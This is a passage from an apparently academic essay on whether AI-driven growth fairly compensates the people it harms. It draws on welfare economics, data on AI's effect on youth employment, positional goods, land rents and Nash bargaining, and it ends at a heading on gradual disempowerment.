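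Present-day billionaires give away much less than they could without reducing their wealth. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. They give away about $50 billion a year, which is roughly 6 percent of that return and about $6 for each person in the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not raise the proportion people give, particularly if technology offers new things to buy for oneself. Some selfish desires may never fade; for example, a person could want a second thousand years of bliss just as much as the first.

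In the simple model, if the builders gave 6 percent of their wages to replaceable workers, they would make up about a quarter of the loss when *A* = 4. Except at the very beginning, when losses are tiny, they would cover all of it only after *A* had passed about 240. So Bostrom and colleagues may be right that minimal generosity is enough in a sufficiently rich world, but wrong about the long period before that. The comparison is rough, since billionaires support many causes besides the people who lose from new technology, and the 6 percent figure excludes the taxes they pay. Still, it suggests that Delivery depends on taxes or shared ownership, and on whether the winners would keep such promises once they held most of the power.

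### What money cannot replace

Suppose a government does tax the winners, and a translator who has lost her work to AI gets her whole income back, on time and for life. This payment might be either of two kinds of compensation that Goodin distinguished in 1989. Means-replacing compensation gives a person another way of pursuing the same ends, as an artificial limb does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation leaves a person as well off overall by offering different ends. His example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved.

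Economists have usually seen no reason to care which of the two a person gets, because someone who is indifferent between two bundles of goods is equally well off with either, and the government may as well provide the cheaper one. Goodin replies that people can be indifferent in two ways. A traveller may not mind whether she takes the high road or the low road, because both get her to the same place with the same effort. She may also not mind whether she visits Glasgow or Edinburgh, because she would enjoy them equally. Closing the high road leaves her no worse off, but sending her to Edinburgh when she has set out for Glasgow overrides her choice.

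Goodin objects to the overriding itself. If somebody sells your house without asking you, an excellent price that you would have accepted is no defence. He also thinks that lives go better with some unity, which forced changes of direction destroy. This complicates Rawls's contrast between one life and many, because on Goodin's view a government that forcibly rearranges one person's goals does a wrong comparable to taking from one person to give to another.

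If our translator worked only for the money, the payment replaces what she lost and frees her working day. If she had built her life around translating novels, it funds her search for something else to live for. She can go on translating, but readers no longer need her to. The hold-harmless tax treats both cases alike because it restores consumption, and a tax return would not show the difference. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) formalizes this problem for rights of personal autonomy. It calls such a right "non-fungible" if no quantity of goods would leave its holder indifferent to a change in it. Standard economic theory says that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets, but redistributing wealth is not enough where non-fungible rights are at stake.

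It is hard to say how common such losses are. The Roskill Commission, which studied sites for a third London airport, asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving away, and 8 percent answered that no price would. Goodin allows that a government may decide the benefits justify building an airport anyway. It should still pay the people it displaces, but it cannot tell them that the payment leaves them with no grounds for complaint.

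Utilitarians can reply that people adapt, and some evidence supports this. Only a minority of residents in the Roskill survey said that no price would persuade them to move. Many people give up a vocation when they retire and live contentedly afterwards. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally improved people's well-being and financial security without greatly reducing how much they work. However, those trials gave people money without taking a vocation away, and people who retire have often chosen to. Goodin also cites psychological research finding that people care more about keeping what they have than about making an equal gain. So there is reason to think that money and new pursuits help, but not that they fully make up for the forced loss of a vocation.

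If a translator recovered completely, she would be as well off as before, and the sacrifice objection would not apply to her. Goodin's complaint would still apply, but it would now concern her autonomy rather than her welfare. Both complaints would apply to anyone who did not recover completely, and Delivery would fail even if such people were as few as the 8 percent who refused to name a price.

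## People harmed before the gains arrive

Some people who would gladly accept money for what they lose may die before they receive it. In Jackson and Kanik's tax model, the government can top up wages as soon as AI pushes them down. If a real government does not, workers whose wages fell must wait for growth to make up their losses.

### Waiting to be repaid

Suppose AI cuts Ruth's income by 30 percent for ten years, and her income then rises to ten times its original level. She loses three years' income in total, and each good year brings nine years' income on top of the original, so she recovers the money in four months. Recovering the welfare takes longer, because she lost the money when she had less of it. On the logarithmic scale, she loses 0.51 units in each bad year and gains 3.32 in each good year, so she makes up the ten-year loss of 5.15 in about nineteen months. From then on she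 is better off over her whole life than if AI had never arrived, and, as with the painful operation, the person who bears the loss also gets the gain.

Suppose she is 60 when the bad years begin. At recent American death rates, about 12 percent of 60-year-olds die before they reach 70, and about 14 percent die before they would be repaid at 71 and a half. Among people who are 40 at the start, about 4 percent die before they would be repaid. The 60-year-olds who survive, many of them retired, are repaid only if pensions rise with the economy.

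A maximizer would accept this. Out of a hundred 60-year-olds, about 14 lose roughly 3 units each, while the other 86 gain nearly 50 each over the rest of their lives, so the gains exceed the losses by about a hundred to one. Faster growth hardly helps the 14. If incomes rose a thousandfold instead of tenfold, the wait after the bad years would shrink from nineteen months to about six, but anyone who died during the bad years would still have had only losses. A man who dies at 68 may be glad that his daughter will be rich, but her wealth does not make up for what he lost.

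A government that foresaw the boom could borrow against it and compensate the people harmed right away. Replacing 30 percent of some people's incomes for ten years is cheap for an economy about to grow tenfold. But lenders would have to believe the forecast, and those who expected to become rich themselves would want high interest to give up money now. Voters would also have to accept the debt before anyone knew whether the growth would come.

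### Engels' pause

The British industrial revolution is the best-known case of workers waiting a long time to gain from new technology. In *Engels' Pause*, Robert Allen (2009) compared estimates of output per worker and real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the prices workers paid. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster, rising by 123 percent while output per worker rose by 90 percent. Allen named the slow period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845, just as their wages were starting to catch up. Allen's explanation is that industry needed a great deal of new capital, a growing share of national income went to the profits that funded it, and wages rose once enough capital was in place.

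Most people who were adults in 1780 had died by 1840. Allen's averages show a small gain of 12 percent, so they mainly describe people who missed out on growth. But some groups lost outright. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings more than halved in the three decades after 1805, while power looms took over their trade.

Historians disagree about the wage figures. Allen relied on an index by Charles Feinstein, and Gregory Clark's alternative shows wages rising considerably faster. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages lagged behind output but disputes Allen's explanation. Crafts finds that wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, and lagged only when measured against the prices of what they bought. Labour's share of national income therefore changed little, and Crafts advises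 economists to look elsewhere for a historical case of technology sharply reducing that share.

On both Allen's and Crafts's accounts, output rose greatly, but for two generations most workers' living standards did not rise comparably. If Allen is right, the owners of capital gained while workers waited, which is close to what critics of utilitarianism have in mind. Crafts's account implies that owners gained much less at workers' expense and that the economy had less to spare for compensation than the output figures suggest.

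### What AI has done to jobs so far

Researchers have begun to look for a similar lag today, with conflicting results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most detailed American study, uses monthly payroll records from ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do.

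They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

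Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which suggests that high borrowing costs were not the whole cause.

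*Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in French hiring. It combined official records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' use of AI. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, allowing for expertise, physical presence and human contact, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 and 6 percent, so people who had jobs were keeping them and there were fewer openings for everyone else. Firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

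Canadian evidence is less clear. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (CityNews, 2026). According to Head Topics' account of the same study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. Earlier in the year, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew whether or not AI could do the work. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the recovery after the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. But the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people in occupations exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work since 2019, while people working in those occupations lose or leave their jobs at about the same rate as others.

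None of these studies finds a fall in total employment, and none isolates the effect of AI. Researchers disagree about whether AI explains young people's difficulties. If it does, the early harm is falling on people who will probably live long enough to be compensated, unlike many of the 60-year-olds. But the effects of a bad start can last. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9 percent less at first and took around ten years to catch up.

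### Risks that nobody agreed to run

A later payment can replace lost income but not a lost life. Superintelligence might cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues generalize their point about the girl in Azerbaijan into the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people whom someone else's activity puts at risk, even if the harm never happens. The principle matters most when payment after the harm is impossible because the victim is dead or whoever caused it cannot pay.

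An AI catastrophe would fit both descriptions, so compensation would have to be a share of the benefits if things go well. The proposal includes a warning that charging innovators for every risk they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, would discourage useful experiments.

The size of the share could be based on the value American regulators place on preventing one death, roughly $13 million. Economists infer this figure from the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous work. At that rate, someone exposed to a 1 percent risk of death would be owed $130,000, a little over three years of the $40,000 basic income in the "Cornucopia" example. Most people would probably want more, because a 1 percent risk is far greater than the job risks used to produce the estimate. The method also gives lower values in poor countries, where people accept less money for the same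 danger. The girl in Azerbaijan would then be owed less than an American for an identical risk, which is odd for a principle based on fairness.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

A share of the benefits improves the girl's prospects, but it does not make her better off in every outcome. A change is a Pareto improvement in prospects if it raises at least one person's expected welfare (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) and lowers nobody's. Philosophers call this standard ex ante because it applies before anyone knows the result. The ex post standard applies to how things turn out for each person.

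The two standards lead to different conclusions when each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. Suppose a technology gives each of the world's 8.3 billion people a 1 percent chance of death and, if they survive, a gain large enough to improve everyone's prospects. The deaths could be unrelated, like fatal reactions to a drug, or a single accident could kill everybody.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
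|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of deaths | 83 million | 83 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1% |

With separate risks, about 83 million people will almost certainly die while the rest gain, although nobody can say in advance who will die. With the shared risk, either everyone gains or everyone dies. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so both cases meet the ex ante standard.

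Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends judging by prospects. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health, but otherwise it does not work and the child dies. If every child gets the second vaccine, about a thousand will die. Yet a parent thinking only of her own child would choose it, so Frick argues that the government can justify the choice to each child separately, without adding up benefits across children.

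This reasoning seems to permit too much, such as a government lottery that picks a few people for fatal medical experiments but saves enough lives to improve everyone's chance of survival. Frick replies that when a plan has several stages, each stage must be justifiable to each person, given what people know by then. Once the lottery has picked someone, she can object to the experiment. The vaccination campaign has no later stage at which anyone deliberately harms a known child. But AI development has many stages, so even if everyone's prospects justified starting it, a government that later knew which workers were losing would, on Frick's test, have to justify to them going on without compensating them.

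Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve (2013), in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!*, argue that improving everyone's prospects is not enough to justify a choice. Suppose a decision-maker can give Ruth and Omar 10 units of welfare each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 21 and the other nothing. The coin toss offers each an average of 10.5, so both have better prospects with it. But if she knew how the coin would land, she would be choosing between 10 each and an outcome in which a particular person gets nothing. If she gave enough priority to the worse off, she would then choose 10 each. Since that is true whichever way the coin lands, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose 10 each even without knowing the result.

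A maximizer would toss the coin even with full information, because 21 is more than 20. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument therefore persuades only people who already care how welfare is distributed, but those are the people the abundance argument is supposed to satisfy. Frick can answer that a decision maker owes each person a justification based on what anybody knows at the time, and that before the toss Ruth has no complaint to weigh against Omar's.

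The argument has much less force against a risk that everyone shares. With full information, we would go ahead if the technology were safe and stop if it were going to kill everyone. Since the missing information would change our decision, we have to weigh the probabilities. A shared risk may still be reckless, but critics who care about outcomes so far have less reason to call it a sacrifice of some people for others. This assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain and lose.

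### People who die while the world waits

Going slower to avoid the risk also leads to deaths. About 62 million people die each year, and advanced AI might produce medicine that could have saved many of them. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In the simplest version of his calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If only expected years of life count, developing superintelligence is worthwhile unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

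That figure is based on valuing the fourteenth century of a person's life as much as the first, and it leaves out people not yet born. It is also based on a comparison between taking the gamble and never taking it, although waiting could make the gamble safer. Bostrom's fuller models allow for this and, under many assumptions, favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

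In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. How long people should keep using it depends heavily on how welfare is measured. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should use it for forty years. By then, consumption is about 55 times higher, and the chance that humanity has died out along the way is one in three. If welfare levels off faster and has an upper limit, they should stop after four or five years, when the total risk has reached about 4 percent. But if AI also lengthens lives, Jones finds that much larger risks become acceptable again, because people are then weighing one risk of death against another.

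Both calculations use averages, but how much a person gains or loses from a delay depends heavily on age. Suppose a one-year delay would lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, and AI medicine would save everybody who was alive when it arrived. The delay would prevent about 83 million expected deaths and cause about 62 million, so counting lives favours waiting. For a 20-year-old American, whose chance of dying in any given year is about 0.1 percent, the delay removes far more risk than it adds. For an 80-year-old, whose chance is about 5 percent, it adds five times as much risk as it removes. At American death rates, the break-even age is in the early sixties. Neither going ahead nor waiting is a Pareto improvement in prospects over the other, since each worsens somebody's chances, and those who die as a result cannot be compensated later.

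## Relative losses and goods that cannot be multiplied

A person who lives to see the boom and ends up with ten times her old income has not lost money by it. But the abundance argument also needs Measure, the premise that being richer means being better off in what matters. Measure could be false in her case if other people have become a hundred times richer than she is.

### Three ways to lose while getting richer

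Suppose Ruth's income rises tenfold and Omar's rises a thousandfold. She might mind having less than he does. Her house is bigger than it used to be, but next to his it looks shabby, and she enjoys it less.

She might also lose a competition. A positional good is one whose value to a person depends on how much of it they have compared with others, and education is the usual example. A degree helps Ruth get a job only if other applicants don't have better ones. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and compared such competition to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift stress in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006) that this has nothing to do with envy. When other applicants get better schooling, Ruth's is worth less to her, even if she never compares herself with them.

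Finally, Omar might outbid Ruth for a garden by the sea. Hirsch counted scarce land as positional too, but it works differently, because the garden is just as pleasant whatever other people own. Ruth's problem is that the number of such gardens is limited and Omar can pay more.

If Ruth didn't know what Omar had, she wouldn't mind having less, but she would still miss out on the job and the garden. Abundance could make the job matter less, since a weak degree does little harm when everyone can live well without working. But seats in parliament, leading roles in films and power over others would stay scarce however rich people became.

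### When welfare depends on the average

A simple way to model the first kind of loss is to subtract something for other people's income:

welfare = ln(own income) − *β* × ln(average income)

The number *β* (beta) measures how much the comparison matters. At 0, Ruth cares only about her own income, and at 1 she cares only about how it compares with the average. Both this model and the land model below are illustrations with invented numbers.

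If Ruth's income rises tenfold while the average rises a thousandfold, her welfare changes by ln 10 − *β* ln 1,000, or 2.30 − 6.91*β*. She is worse off whenever *β* is above one third.

| *β* | Change in Ruth's welfare if her income rises tenfold | Rise in income she needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.30 | none |
| 0.2 | +0.92 | 4-fold |
| 1/3 | 0 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | −1.15 | 32-fold |
| 0.8 | −3.22 | 251-fold |
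| 1 | −4.61 | 1,000-fold |

If everyone's income grew by the same factor, everyone would gain as long as *β* was below 1. If *β* were 1, such growth would benefit nobody. A Pareto improvement would then be impossible, because nobody can rise relative to the average without somebody else falling. The abundance argument therefore works only if *β* is fairly small or growth is fairly even.

### What people choose and how they feel

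In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000, with prices the same in both. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 percent preferred the world where they earned $50,000.

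Moving from the first world to the second doubles a person's own income and multiplies everyone else's by eight, so in the model only somebody with a *β* above one third would refuse. Ruth loses above the same threshold, so the survey, taken at face value, implies that nearly half of the respondents would be worse off in her position. The choice was hypothetical, though, and some respondents may not have believed that prices would stay the same when everybody else was so rich. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) reports mostly similar results in France.

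The answers also varied by type of good. *Mea Culpa*, Robin Hanson's summary of the surveys, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the things people most want to have more of than others do. Health, safety and vacation time were among the goods for which comparison with others mattered least. If AI's benefits came mainly as better medicine and more free time, relative losses would offset less of those benefits.

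Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) studied how people say they feel rather than what they say they would choose. It matched two rounds of interviews with thousands of Americans to average earnings in their local areas. Among people with similar incomes, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as a similar fall in a person's own income, which would put *β* close to 1.

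Areas differ in many ways besides earnings, so an experiment gives cleaner evidence. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about a newspaper website that published the pay of California's public employees. A few days later they surveyed all staff, including those they hadn't emailed. Their main analysis covers 6,411 people. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. It did not make people above the median more satisfied. The email raised the share of staff who used the site only from about 20 to 50 percent, so the effect on those who looked because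 of it was probably larger.

If the low-paid staff had cared only about their own future income, the news might have cheered them up, because it suggested that they could earn more. But the satisfaction measure included a question about whether pay was fair, so some of them may have felt wronged rather than envious. Card and colleagues also cite a study by Peter Kuhn and others in which people whose neighbours won the lottery did not become less happy, so perhaps it matters how the neighbours got their money.

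People will even pay for a good whose only use is to be seen by others. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money by working and could spend it on digital decals, which did nothing except appear on other people's screens. Their spending rose about one-for-one with what the rest of their group spent, and they spent more when the others could identify them.

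How the harm grows as the gap widens also matters. In the logarithmic model, the harm from falling behind has no limit, but in the model that best fits the decal data, each further step behind hurts less and the harm levels off. Card and colleagues found that rank mattered more than the size of the gap, which would also limit the harm, since nobody can rank below last. Freer and colleagues reject models based purely on rank, so the two studies disagree about the details. If the harm is limited in either way, a large enough rise in Ruth's own income could outweigh it, provided that extra income kept adding to her welfare. Nobody has tested this with a hundredfold gap between people who used to be equals.

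### The dispute about growth and happiness

In 1974, Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet economic growth does not seem to make a country happier over time. Social comparison would explain both findings. The rich compare themselves with people who have less, but when all incomes rise together, nobody's relative position improves.

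The Easterlin paradox still has defenders. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reviews evidence from up to 123 countries and finds no meaningful link between long-run growth and long-run changes in happiness, in poor countries as well as rich ones. By its largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. Economics Observatory also reports no significant link in high-income countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) treat the paradox as settled and base part of their case against growth-driven AI on it.

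On the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth would raise happiness by one point per century. Over a century, that extra growth multiplies income by about 2.7. A thousandfold rise in income is roughly seven such multiplications, so it would add about seven points on a scale of about ten. This extrapolation is weak, since most of the estimates are smaller and happiness cannot rise past the top of the scale. But an effect too small to matter at ordinary rates of growth could still be large if AI abundance made growth extraordinary.

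Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that the paradox arises because people reinterpret the scale as life improves, so a 7 today may describe a better life than a 7 did in the 1950s. They correct for this by using people's ratings of their past lives as well as their present ones. Suppose Americans rated their lives at 7 in both 1960 and 1970, but in 1970 said they had been at 5 ten years earlier. By their own account their lives had improved, even though the rating stayed at 7. With this correction, Americans' well-being rose on a par with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s. However, the method depends on memory, and people who like to think they have made progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

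Even if Easterlin was right, growth that lifts everyone together sacrifices nobody, though it disappointingly leaves people about as happy as before. Uneven growth could undermine the abundance argument. O'Connor cites work by Mikucka and colleagues, who found that happiness is more likely to rise alongside growth when inequality is stable or falling and people keep up their social ties. In the wage model where translators lose while engineers gain, inequality would rise unless taxes closed the gap.

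### Bidding for land

Ruth can lose a house to Omar without envying him. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, points out that AI may make software, design and manufactured goods very cheap while the supply of land, good locations, energy connections and human attention stays fixed or grows slowly.

Suppose Ruth and Omar start with equal incomes, and each spends a share *s* of it on renting land and the rest on produced goods. Their welfare is

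(1 − *s*) × ln(produced goods) + *s* × ln(land)

The price of produced goods stays the same, and there is no more land to be had. Ruth's income then rises tenfold and Omar's a thousandfold. Together they have 505 times as much to spend, so land costs 505 times as much. Ruth's share of it falls from 50 percent to 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. Her welfare changes by

(1 − *s*) × ln 10 + *s* × ln(0.0099 / 0.5) = 2.30 − 6.22*s*

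| Share of income spent on land (*s*) | Change in Ruth's welfare | Change in Omar's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.68 | +6.29 |
| 0.2 | +1.06 | +5.66 |
| 0.37 | 0 | +4.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.81 | +3.80 |

If *s* is above about 0.37, Ruth is worse off despite having ten times as many produced goods. Housing takes about a third of American household spending, but much of that pays for buildings, furniture and heating, so the share spent on land is well below 0.37. At today's spending patterns, Ruth gains. But people who already have all the produced goods they want may spend a larger share of their money on what is still scarce. The threshold also falls as Omar gets richer. If his income rose a millionfold, Ruth would lose at any *s* above about 0.18.

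In Song's model, which holds the economy's basic resources fixed, automation makes goods cheaper but raises land rents only if people then spend less in total on those goods. If the price of the goods halves and people buy fewer than twice as many, they have more money left to bid for land, and rents rise. If they buy more than twice as many, rents fall.

Ownership matters even more. Suppose Ruth had owned half of the land from the start, and her other income rose tenfold while Omar's rose a thousandfold. In Song's model, the share of the land a person uses is a weighted average of her share of land ownership and her share of other income. With *s* at 0.37, Ruth would use about 19 percent of the land and rent the rest of her half to Omar. The rent would bring her produced goods to 193 times what she had before. She could not end up worse off, because she could have kept all her land and spent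 only her higher income.

The people most at risk are therefore tenants and anyone too young to have bought a home. A government could protect them by spreading the ownership of land, though Song shows that this can backfire when some people have land but little income and others have income but little land. Dividing the land equally then takes away the asset that let the poorer earners keep up.

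A fixed stock may also stop being scarce. In the same model, a fixed stock of computer chips earns almost no rent once better technology lets people get all the output they want from it, but keeps earning rent if it sets a hard limit on output. Land can behave either way, since taller buildings add floor space to a plot but can't create more plots with a sea view.

### Whether envy should count

Some utilitarians would leave envy out of the sum. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, excluded envy and malice as antisocial preferences. In his view, utilitarianism expresses goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards Ruth does not oblige anyone to take her side when she resents Omar's success.

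A utilitarian who leaves out envy ignores real unhappiness because of its source, and so no longer counts everything that makes people's lives go well or badly. Leaving out envy also deals with only one kind of loss. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that other people's spending often causes large, tangible losses as well as bad feelings. If richer families bid up the price of houses near good schools, for example, even a family with no interest in status must pay more or send its children to a worse school. Frank proposes charging for such spending as governments charge for pollution. The land model contains no envy, so leaving envy out doesn't change it.

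### More ladders, virtual beaches

Nozick suggests in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a society can avoid widespread low self-esteem if people value many different things and have no common ranking of them. Ruth may not care about Omar's money if she is the best chess player in town.

The pay experiment gives this reply some support. At the Los Angeles campus, 87 percent of those who visited the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, while only about a quarter looked up high-profile employees or people at other campuses. If most comparisons are this local, distant billionaires may hardly matter. But people don't fully choose whom they compare themselves with, and AI might enrich some of Ruth's colleagues and neighbours too. Money may also buy status in new fields. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machines meet more of people's needs,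 demand will shift towards status, artificial scarcity and things like live theatre and handmade goods, which people value partly because they cannot be mass-produced.

Virtual goods could help with the shortage of land. A virtual beach has room for everyone, and if Ruth liked it as much as a real one, she would have less reason to bid against Omar. But people can make virtual goods scarce on purpose. The decals in the experiment had value only in comparison with other people's. *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (2025) applies a similar idea to NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people often buy for images anyone can copy. Its model assumes that buyers gain from owning more than others and lose at least as much from owning less. In the model, buyers also benefit when others own NFTs too, so status goods need not be purely competitive.

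In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler partly answers the problem of competition for status by arguing that vast growth makes even very unequal wealth compatible with high living standards for everyone. That answer is probably enough for the world's poorest people. It is hard to believe that someone who goes from hunger to comfort is worse off because others now own starships, and the surveys suggest that people care least about their relative position in health and safety. But many people already have a high standard of living, and they could keep or even improve it while losing the home or the standing that mattered more to them.

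### How a utilitarian counts relative losses

A utilitarian can accept all of this. If Ruth's relative position affects her welfare, it belongs in the sum with everything else. Take the average-income model with *β* at 0.5, and suppose that the average rises a thousandfold in two different ways:

| | Ruth | Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both incomes rise 1,000-fold | +3.45 | +3.45 | +6.91 |
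| Ruth's rises 10-fold, Omar's 1,990-fold | −1.15 | +4.14 | +2.99 |

A maximizer that could divide the gains freely would choose equal growth, and nobody would lose. Counting relative losses makes unequal growth look worse, which gives utilitarians a further reason to share the gains, and perhaps to tax status spending as Frank proposes. But if the only choice is between unequal growth and no growth, a maximizer picks unequal growth. Ruth is then ten times richer but still worse off than before. Her loss is included in the utilitarian calculation, but Omar's gain outweighs it, and this is what the critics object to.

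## Loss of power and bargaining leverage

The examples so far gave Ruth ten times her old income without explaining why anyone would pay it to her. If she earns it because Omar needs her work, she can defend it by threatening to stop. If Omar or a government pays it voluntarily, it lasts only as long as they are willing to pay. AI could therefore make Ruth richer while reducing her bargaining power. That would count against Measure if power matters to people, and against Delivery if those who hold the power later stop sharing.

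### What each side could get alone

Economists often model leverage with a theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two parties can produce something together, but only if they agree how to divide it. If they don't, each gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it could get alone. Nash showed that only one division meets a few plausible conditions, such as treating parties in identical positions identically. That division maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If each unit of output is worth the same to both, each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what cooperation adds.

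Suppose that an owner and a worker can produce 100 together before AI and 1,000 afterwards:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output if they agree | 100 | 1,000 |
| Owner's payoff without a deal | 20 | 980 |
| Worker's payoff without a deal | 20 | 5 |
| What cooperation adds | 60 | 15 |
| Owner ends with | 50 | 987.5 |
| Worker ends with | 50 | 12.5 |

Output has grown tenfold and the worker has lost three quarters of her income, because the owner hardly needs her any more. (If both measure welfare by the logarithm of income, she does slightly worse and ends with about 11, since the poorer party is more anxious to reach a deal.)

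Growth by itself works in her favour. If output after AI is 1,000 and she would still get 5 alone, her income depends on how much the owner could produce without her:

| Owner's payoff without a deal | 20 | 500 | 905 | 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker ends with | 492.5 | 252.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

She is worse off than before AI only if the owner can produce more than nine tenths of the output alone. Erik Brynjolfsson drew a similar contrast in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap". He argued that people remain indispensable and can claim a share of the gains when machines extend what they can do, but lose bargaining power when machines imitate and replace them. He called this a trap because people who lose economic power also lose the political power they would need to change course. He thought engineers, businesses and governments all had too strong an incentive to automate, partly because the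 United States taxed labour more heavily than capital.

A transfer of 37.5 would bring the worker back to 50 and take less than 4 percent of the owner's 987.5. But nothing in the bargain makes the owner pay. Before AI, the owner would have lost 30 out of 50 if the worker refused to cooperate, but now the owner would lose 7.5 out of 987.5 and could easily bear it.

### Promises that need power behind them

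The worker could try to get a promise while she still has leverage. In their work on why nineteenth-century European elites extended the vote, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why such promises often fail. An elite facing unrest can offer to share its wealth, but protesters eventually go home, and then the elite has little reason to keep its word. Protesters who foresee this will reject the offer. The vote is a more credible concession because it lets protesters set taxes after the unrest has ended. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, though, elites may still overthrow democracy in a coup if they lose enough to redistribution and would lose little from the coup.

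AI could create the same problem over a longer period. Workers have the most leverage while the economy still needs them, but output is then modest and a large transfer would be expensive. By the time output has grown enough to make the transfer cheap, workers can no longer insist on it. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI models, concludes that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

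However, a later government can repeal an early tax. Ownership gives better protection because it raises what the worker gets without a deal. If she owned 3.8 percent of the machines, their output would bring her 37.5 whether or not the owner cooperated, and she would end with 50. She would not depend on anyone's generosity, though she would still need a state that protected her property.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that owning property is enough. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections when the industrial revolution began. They mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" about how people would lose even a small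 permanent income from the machine economy, but he claims they would be very vulnerable.

### Gradual disempowerment

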